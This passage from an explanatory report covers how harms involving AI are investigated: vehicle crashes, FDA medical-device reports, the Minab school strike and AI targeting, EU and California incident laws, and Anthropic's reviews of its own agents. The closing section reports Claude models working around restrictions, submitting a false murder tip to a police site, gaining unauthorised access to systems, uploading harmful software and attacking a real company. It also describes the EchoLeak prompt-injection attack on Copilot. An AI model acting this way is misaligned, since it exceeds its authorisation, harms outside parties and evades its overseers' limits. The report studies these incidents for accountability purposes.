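None of these inquiries has produced a probable cause, which only the NTSB issues.

| Inquiry | Latest published step | Probable cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB, Austin school buses | Preliminary report, March 2026 | Not yet determined |
| NTSB, Santa Monica | Preliminary report, March 2026 | Not yet determined |
| NHTSA, Waymo and school buses | Recall query, November 2026, replacing the 2025 evaluation | Outside its role |
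| NHTSA, Santa Monica | Evaluation opened, January 2026 | Outside its role |
| NHTSA, Avride | Recall, August 2026 | Outside its role |

Waymo's account of the August release is therefore the manufacturer's own explanation, and NHTSA is now examining it. Koopman expects the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to complete its final report on the school buses, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

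## Medical devices and clinical decisions: tracing harm through software and staff

Most medical software only advises a doctor, nurse or patient, who decides what to do. It may outline a tumour, estimate a risk or suggest a drug. In a driverless car, by contrast, the software that misjudges a stopped school bus also drives the car past it. An investigator of medical harm therefore has to trace whether the software's output affected the person's decision and whether that decision led to the harm. The patient was usually already ill, which could also explain the harm.

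### From patient data to treatment

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) divides the path to harm into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's output, the staff's response to it, a change in care, and harm. Someone can catch an error at any stage before the last. Harm can also follow from a correct output, as seems to have happened with a heart monitor sold to consumers.

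The monitor records the heart's electrical activity and can detect several irregular rhythms, but not heart attacks. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe five people who got a result of "normal sinus rhythm" while having a heart attack. The result may have been right each time, because the heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack. One user, who had a completely blocked artery, took it to mean nothing was wrong and delayed seeking care. The manufacturer attributed these cases to user error because the labelling said the device did not detect heart attacks. A warning beside every normal result might also have prevented the delay, so by the counterfactual test the display may have contributed as well as the user.

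The user thought the delay had probably made the damage worse, but the blocked artery would have done some damage anyway. In the Tempe crash, speed and distance were enough to estimate what earlier braking would have done. No similar formula exists for the course of one person's illness, and doctors know mainly how groups of patients fare.

Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with some condition survive if treated promptly, and 70 if treated late. Of the 30 who die after late treatment, about 20 would have died anyway and the delay killed about 10. The records may not show which 10. For any one of the 30, the chance that the delay was fatal is one in three. A court that had only these figures and required proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 30 claims.

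A doctor might have made the same decision without the software. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask a language model for advice on a patient. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115. Clinicians seemed to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

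The model may not have caused every error in those 67 adoptions. The reviewers inferred adoption from the notes. They also found broadly similar kinds of safety concerns in the clinicians' own initial notes for 547 visits, so some clinicians might have made the same mistake unaided.

A control group can show how patients would have fared without the tool, at least as a group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same clinics, which randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a similar tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 percent lower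 to 8 percent higher. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and even a much larger one could not show whether the advice had harmed a particular patient.

### Reports to the FDA

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. The first systematic analysis of MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices, published in 2023, covered 266 reports on 25 devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021.

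| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm to a patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How someone used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Problems with use were therefore about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. But 184 of the 266 reports concerned one model of mammography machine, and most of the device problems were breakdowns, such as a scanner arm moving by itself. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm's wrong result. The comparison is largely between misuse and faulty machinery, so it provides little evidence about whether misuse is more dangerous than an algorithm's errors. The reporting rules could also explain part of the gap. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, while it may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

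Later studies found more reports but little more information about the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app. Many of the meter's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The FDA's database classed two of the 943 events as deaths, but nothing in the details of either report suggested that the device was involved.

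Babic and colleagues also question the label "injury" for a case from January 2019. HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, had given a reassuring result for a patient who later developed serious chest pain. Doctors then found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow, which sold the software, investigated the error itself and attributed it to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that the device did not cause the injury. However, the FDA's rules, as they summarise them, count user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so the label may have been correct. If the analyst's work was a normal step in producing the result, the mistake was also part of how the product worked.

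Other counts differ widely. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The counts cover different periods and different lists of devices. Device classifications have no code for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), so researchers have to identify the relevant products themselves.

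Recalls offer another way to look for causes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. Devices with reported usage problems had about three times the recall rate of others, though the plausible range ran from no difference to eleven times the rate. Ren and colleagues write that such problems most often triggered recalls, but their data show only which devices had usage problems and which were recalled, not whether the problems led to the recalls.

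### A navigation system before and after AI

In 2021 the device company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in about the three years before the change and at least 100 since. At least ten of the later reports involved injuries, including two strokes after damage to a major artery.

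Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons' reporting habits had stayed the same, the number of operations would have had to grow about ninefold to explain the increase. But nobody has published the number of operations, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Publicity about the new feature could also have made people more willing to report. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence of a cause than a comparison of error rates per operation would be.

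According to Acclarent, TruDi's learned component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed instruments in the wrong place. A navigation system has to locate instruments with or without the learned component, so such an error would not by itself show that machine learning was at fault. An investigator would need the scan, the software version and a log of the displayed positions to compare with the instruments' actual positions.

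The two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to them. Acclarent denies this, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. A court order keeps important records in the lawsuits from the public.

### What the reports leave out

None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined gave the location of the event. Seventy-three percent did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. The date was missing from 32 percent. Without a date, an investigator may be unable to tell which software version was running. Sebin and Sebin cite a finding that 44.9 percent of AI devices in radiology had received software updates, so a product's name often does not identify the model.

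One proposal is for reports to record the version, the condition of the input data, the output and its stated uncertainty, and what the user did in response. The FDA's current forms do not reliably capture these details. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on AI devices. The reviewers thought AI might have contributed in 108 and had too little information to tell in another 148.

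Without a record of the user's actions, outsiders cannot check a company's claim of user error. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some of these reports. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one event and that some of the other cases involved problems displaying data, but declined to explain each case fully. Both explanations could be true if the display confused users, and the cause would then be the design as well as the user's mistake.

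Babic and colleagues argue that reports on single cases, even complete ones, will miss faults that appear only across many patients. In their example, a model gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model may still be sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong.

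### AI morbidity and mortality review

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without punishing anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar review for errors and near misses involving clinical AI. Staff would report the case and save the prompt, the output and any logs. A panel with clinical, technical and safety expertise would then reconstruct the event, classify it and assign repairs. If the logs or the model version were missing, the panel would still finish its review but record the gap as a possible weakness in the hospital's controls.

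The panel would use an approach called "tool-in-loop attribution". It would trace where the risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's data to the hospital's response, without having to choose between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. One example involves methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. Taking it daily can be fatal.

| Stage | Methotrexate example |
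| --- | --- |
| Patient's data | Outside records give a 10 mg dose but no frequency; the pill bottle says daily |
| Model's output | Refill at 10 mg daily, with blood tests in six weeks |
| Display | Not described |
| Clinician's interpretation and action | None; the case is hypothetical |
| Consequence | Severe poisoning if a doctor had followed the advice |
| Repairs | An automatic check on frequency, verification of the patient's medicines, warnings, a pharmacist's review and monitoring of similar refills |

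The panel would next sort the case under four headings. The trigger was the incomplete record and the wrong instruction on the bottle. The mechanism was that the model treated that instruction as correct and failed to detect a well-known danger. The clinical pathway, or effect on care, was an unsafe recommendation. The corrective action was the list of repairs.

The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had instructions to name any missing information that affected its recommendation, but it did not mention the missing frequency. Its instructions therefore allowed a better answer. A correct label on the bottle would probably have prevented the error too, yet none of the listed repairs involves the model's developer or whoever printed the label. A patient's history also complicates the counterfactual test. If the woman had already been taking the drug daily and later fell ill, reviewers would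 have to separate the harm caused by her earlier tablets from that caused by the refill.

Mui and colleagues have not tested the method on real incidents. They wrote five short cases, obtained the answers from chatbots and had two clinicians classify them. The clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and each case had one fairly clear error. Outsiders working from incomplete records might agree much less often. The cases also include no real display, clinician's decision or patient outcome, so they do not test the stages that tool-in-loop attribution adds to an ordinary check of the model's answer.

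### Blame-free review and accountability

Staff are more likely to admit that they followed bad advice if the admission will not be used to punish them. But a review that blames nobody could also suit a vendor with a defective product, or a hospital that bought it without testing it. Mui and colleagues reply that the process should be "blame-free but not accountability-free". Each repair would have a named owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan. The panel would be independent of the vendor and the AI's developers, report to the hospital's safety committee, and have set criteria for taking a case to regulators.

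This makes people answerable for repairs, but not for the harm. The panel could assign a repair to a vendor, but if the vendor refused, the hospital would have to rely on its contract or stop using the product. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) addresses part of this gap by proposing rules on who may challenge an AI device's performance and who must respond. The hospital would also be reviewing its own decisions to buy and deploy the software, whereas the NTSB is independent of the companies and agencies it investigates.

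Confidentiality adds to the difficulty. Mui and colleagues note that American law may protect the review's material as "patient safety work product", which generally keeps the analysis, but not the patient's original medical records, out of court. The NTSB publishes its reports, so other companies and regulators can learn from them, but a hospital could keep its findings to itself. Mui and colleagues only suggest sharing anonymised cases.

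*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) points out that FDA authorisation does not settle questions of negligence or product liability, so an injured patient can still sue. The patient's lawyers would need the prompt, the output and the model version, but the hospital may have saved these only because staff reported the case for a blame-free review. The lawyers' access to them would depend on whether the hospital also kept them in its ordinary records.

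## Minab, 2026, and the laws on who may investigate

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform made by Palantir. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

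The US military is investigating its own decisions, as a hospital does when it reviews its own use of clinical AI. It has not published its findings, and no public record shows what Maven did with this target.

### What is publicly established

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and in June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Strong evidence contradicts him. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

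The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had once been part of the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

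A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The military opened a formal investigation. KEYT reported that the findings reached Central Command in April, but an official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter demanding the complete, unredacted investigation. By October the report was nearly finished, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers were holding it until after the elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which also cited Bloomberg. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details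 within a month.

### Three explanations

Press reports citing American officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. They could all be true.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes military experts as saying that the military would have taken the building off its target list if it had identified it as a school. If they are right, the database error passes the counterfactual test, but it is a latent condition that also needs explaining. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon office that was updating the lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. A former branch chief there told the Associated Press that the lists were known to be out of date.

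Accounts differ on whether the analyst's warning was lost or ignored. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the analyst's discovery did not spread widely enough and the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) instead asks why the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns and left the school on the target list for years. Connecting the databases would fix the failure to share the warning, but it would do little if someone read the warning and did not act on it.

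"Over-reliance on AI" is the vaguest of the three, partly because accounts of Maven's role differ. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarised documents, and thinks the Minab compound was probably already on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be right if the software ranked old targets and presented them as suggestions. In that case, it might have influenced whether the military struck the school that day without assessing what the building was.

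AI could also have contributed by speeding up targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. Approving targets with so little checking would be relying on AI, even if every output accurately copied the database.

Albergotti's sources blame people and think AI could have prevented the strike. Software that compares satellite images might have flagged the school's new walls and separate entrance, but nobody has said whether reviewers asked for such a comparison. His sources mostly describe how the military normally chooses targets rather than how it chose this one, so their accounts do not rule out a contribution from Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015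 and 2021. Those strikes show that the military could make such mistakes before it had language models in its targeting software, but they do not show that the software played no part in this one.

Much of the legal argument does not depend on AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that criticism would apply equally to a target chosen without AI.

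### The records that would separate them

| Question | Record that would help answer it |
| --- | --- |
| How did the building get onto that day's strike list? | Maven's log for the target, showing whether a person, an old list or a model proposed it |
| What did the target developers know? | The database entry, its edit history and the dates of the satellite images |
| Did anyone receive the 2019 warning? | The analyst's note, its distribution list and a log of who opened it |
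| What did a language model contribute? | The model and version, the documents it received and the text it produced |
| Did anyone check? | Requests for vetting or image comparison, and the time reviewers spent on the target |

If the records show that a language model received a document mentioning the school but left the school out of its summary, the model would have contributed directly, provided that someone relied on the summary. If none of its documents mentioned the school, the failure lay in what people had given it. If no model handled the target, AI could have contributed only by speeding up the campaign, and investigators would need to compare review times with those in earlier wars to test this.

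The public record does not establish which model to examine. Most reports name Claude, but Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* describes a government legal brief that says Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, also uses Grok.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The article also reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Both statements can be true, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as designed. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the logs.

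Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. His explanation identifies who had the authority to strike, but not whether the software shaped what that person knew.

Two later developments provide little evidence about the cause. In November the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The test used a newer model and did not replay February's inputs. The military and Palantir have also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now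 flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence but still cannot correct the official databases itself. Flagging inconsistencies might have saved the school, but the absence of that check in February would not show that Maven had introduced the error.

### Investigators with legal powers

Central Command planned the campaign, commissioned the investigation and reviewed its findings, and the Pentagon decides when to publish them. American law separates these roles for transport accidents. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the department's regulators, as it did after the Tempe crash. It can enter premises, inspect and test wreckage, and subpoena witnesses and documents. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same political party. But its independence is limited, because the president appoints the members,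 and in May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown.

Manufacturers that join an NTSB investigation as parties can propose findings but take no part in the agency's analysis. The NTSB can also remove them, as it did Tesla in 2018 after the company published data from the California barrier crash during the investigation. Tesla lost its place in the fact-finding, but the agency could still subpoena its data. No similar body has authority over an American military strike.

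Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. The lawyers Cruise hired could not require answers from the two remote operators who never gave them an interview. The Act also makes it an offence for the companies it regulates to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

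The inspectors' remit covers vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, so it would not have extended to the Ford or Tesla crashes, in which the law treated a human as the driver. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives the first investigation to the company. It applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and assessing credit. A serious incident is one in which an incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

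- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" covers harm that an AI system causes by influencing a person's decision. If an emergency call centre's software wrongly ranks a caller as low priority, the dispatcher follows the ranking and sends the ambulance late, and the caller dies, the dispatcher's role does not exempt the provider from reporting the death.

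A provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
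| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A suspected link between an AI system and a death is enough to require a report, and the provider may file an incomplete one first. A report therefore doesn't establish that the AI caused the harm, and counting reports as confirmed cases will overstate AI's role.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule addresses the problem of revised software, which arose after the Tempe crash. But the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it could inform them and then overwrite the model. The Act also requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but the Key Largo victims' lawyers first asked Tesla for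 its data four years after the crash.

Article 73's formal start date was 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, not Article 73. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until that chapter applies.

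Even then, it will not cover most of the accidents described so far. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Cars fall under separate vehicle-safety law, and makers of medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because they already report injuries under medical device rules.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

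The law counts four kinds of incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

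The last kind requires no injury, so SB 53 can cover a near miss that Article 73 would not. It is narrower in most other respects. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Someone therefore has to judge causation before deciding whether that part of the law applies, and the developer will usually have the best evidence and a reason to read it favourably.

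A report under SB 53 must explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. Unlike Article 73, SB 53 does not require the developer to investigate the cause or preserve the model.

### When a court may presume the cause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. When the product has a learned component, the manufacturer often holds the evidence of the defect and of the causal link.

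If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to establish causation, but the court presumes it once a defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

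If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a patient has a stroke after a surgical navigation system allegedly shows an instrument in the wrong place. The manufacturer discloses its records, but experts cannot reconstruct what the screen displayed. If the patient shows that a positioning error probably damaged an artery, the court could presume both the defect and the causal link. The manufacturer would then have to pay unless it could show that the display was right or that something else caused the stroke.

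That judgment would decide who bears the consequences of the uncertainty without resolving it. It would not establish whether the error came from a learned component, a hand-written rule or a badly calibrated sensor, so an engineer could not use it to choose a repair. The presumption also does not help every patient who has difficulty proving their case. In the earlier example of delayed treatment, each death had a one-in-three chance of being due to the delay, which would hardly count as likely.

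The directive also differs from the Florida law under which Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of the compensation for the Key Largo crash. A company liable under the directive owes the injured person the full amount even if a third party's act contributed, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. A European court could therefore order full compensation without deciding how much of the fault was the driver's.

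## AI agents that acted outside their instructions: Anthropic's investigation of its own models

When an AI agent misbehaves during its developer's own tests, the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence and investigates first. Anthropic published several such investigations of its Claude models in 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases in which Claude took actions Anthropic had not intended, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies.

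Anthropic sorted Claude's behaviour into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on access to data, and bypassing the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, and it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It called the impact of the cases identified "to date" minimal, so more cases may emerge.

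Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company said it was modifying its training to make this less likely. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders but makes it harder to judge whether the new training works, because a model that can't reach real websites can't misuse them, however it was trained.

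### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders listed.

The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers" and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop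 their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

"Minimal" fairly describes the outcome but understates the risk. The spam label kept the harm small. Without it, a detective might have spent days following up the tip, and for nearly three months nobody could have warned the department that an AI had written it.

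Persistence does not fit this case well because it requires an obstacle, and filling in a form on a page that invites tips looks more like completing the task than working around a restriction. If Claude's instructions told it to stop before submitting anything, it disobeyed them. Otherwise, it did roughly what they asked, and the main fault was in the instructions. Anthropic applied the term "persistence" to most of the behaviour, not all of it, so the tip may be an exception.

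### Searching the transcripts

Nobody outside Anthropic recognised the tip for what it was, so the company had to find it in its own records. A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic of four more serious incidents shows how difficult such a search can be. In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside contractor. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

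Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model received, wrote and did. It reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

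The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those, identified the same four incidents, and found no others that were as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but a weak one, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases, such as the ones Anthropic reported in October. Staff found the fourth incident only because they were gathering records for an outside investigator.

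### System, context and cognition

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for getting from such records to causes. It has three categories:

- System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
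- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as how someone defined it, which tools the agent had and what information it received.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain before the harm, and system and contextual factors give rise to them.

Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator would need to test each possible cause. They published the framework before the police tip, so the application below is not theirs.

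| Category | Hypothesis about the tip | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System: feedback | Training rewarded finishing a task more than stopping | Training and feedback records, change logs |
| System: scaffolding | No check came between the model and the submit button | Scaffolding code, logs of each component |
| Context: task | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms | The system prompt and task prompt |
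| Context: tools | The browser could submit forms on live sites, which the task did not require | Tool permissions, the state of the form before and after |
| Cognitive: observation | The model overlooked text explaining the form's purpose | The page as the model received it, the chain of thought |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model treated a live form as a practice form | The chain of thought, a replay on a copy of the page |
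| Cognitive: decision | The model registered that the form was live and submitted it anyway | The chain of thought, a replay with clearer warnings |

Several of these could be true at once. The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for the cognitive errors, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its actions. A replay would require the same model version and runtime settings. It would also require a saved copy of the page, because using the live site could send the police a second false tip.

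An investigator can do none of this if the records are gone. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The tip came from Anthropic's own work, not a customer's, and enough of the record survived for the company to describe the task. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and nobody had noticed for 81 days, the 30-day default would have erased the log seven weeks before anyone noticed. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing.

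Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest storing logs longer from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases from a user's account. Logs often contain personal information, so storing them longer increases the risk to privacy. The police website's own record confirmed that the tip was submitted, much as Austin's bus cameras confirmed Waymo's violations, but investigators can't tell from a website's record why an agent submitted a form.

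### Whether "cognitive error" explains the act

Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do. This caution is sensible, but it means that citing a cognitive error as the cause may only restate what the agent did. For example, concluding that Claude sent the tip because of a decision-making error adds almost nothing to the fact that Claude sent it.

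In a case study, Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the office assistant reveal confidential data. They suggest that Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, which would be an error of understanding, or distinguished them and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision. The public information does not show which occurred.

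A label begins to explain an agent's behavior when it leads to a prediction that the other labels don't. For example, clear evidence that the site was live should have stopped Claude if it took the police form for a practice form, but should make little difference if it would have submitted the form regardless. A developer can test this by restarting the model partway through the recorded transcript with the evidence changed, a method Anthropic calls resampling. This applies the counterfactual test to the agent itself, which investigators could not do with Uber's test operator or Tesla's driver.

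Anthropic used resampling on three of the incidents it assessed in September. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which looks like a misunderstanding, but its behaviour changed little when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous.

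In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. Stating more clearly which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented this attack, but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

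The third incident shows why a single run can mislead. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

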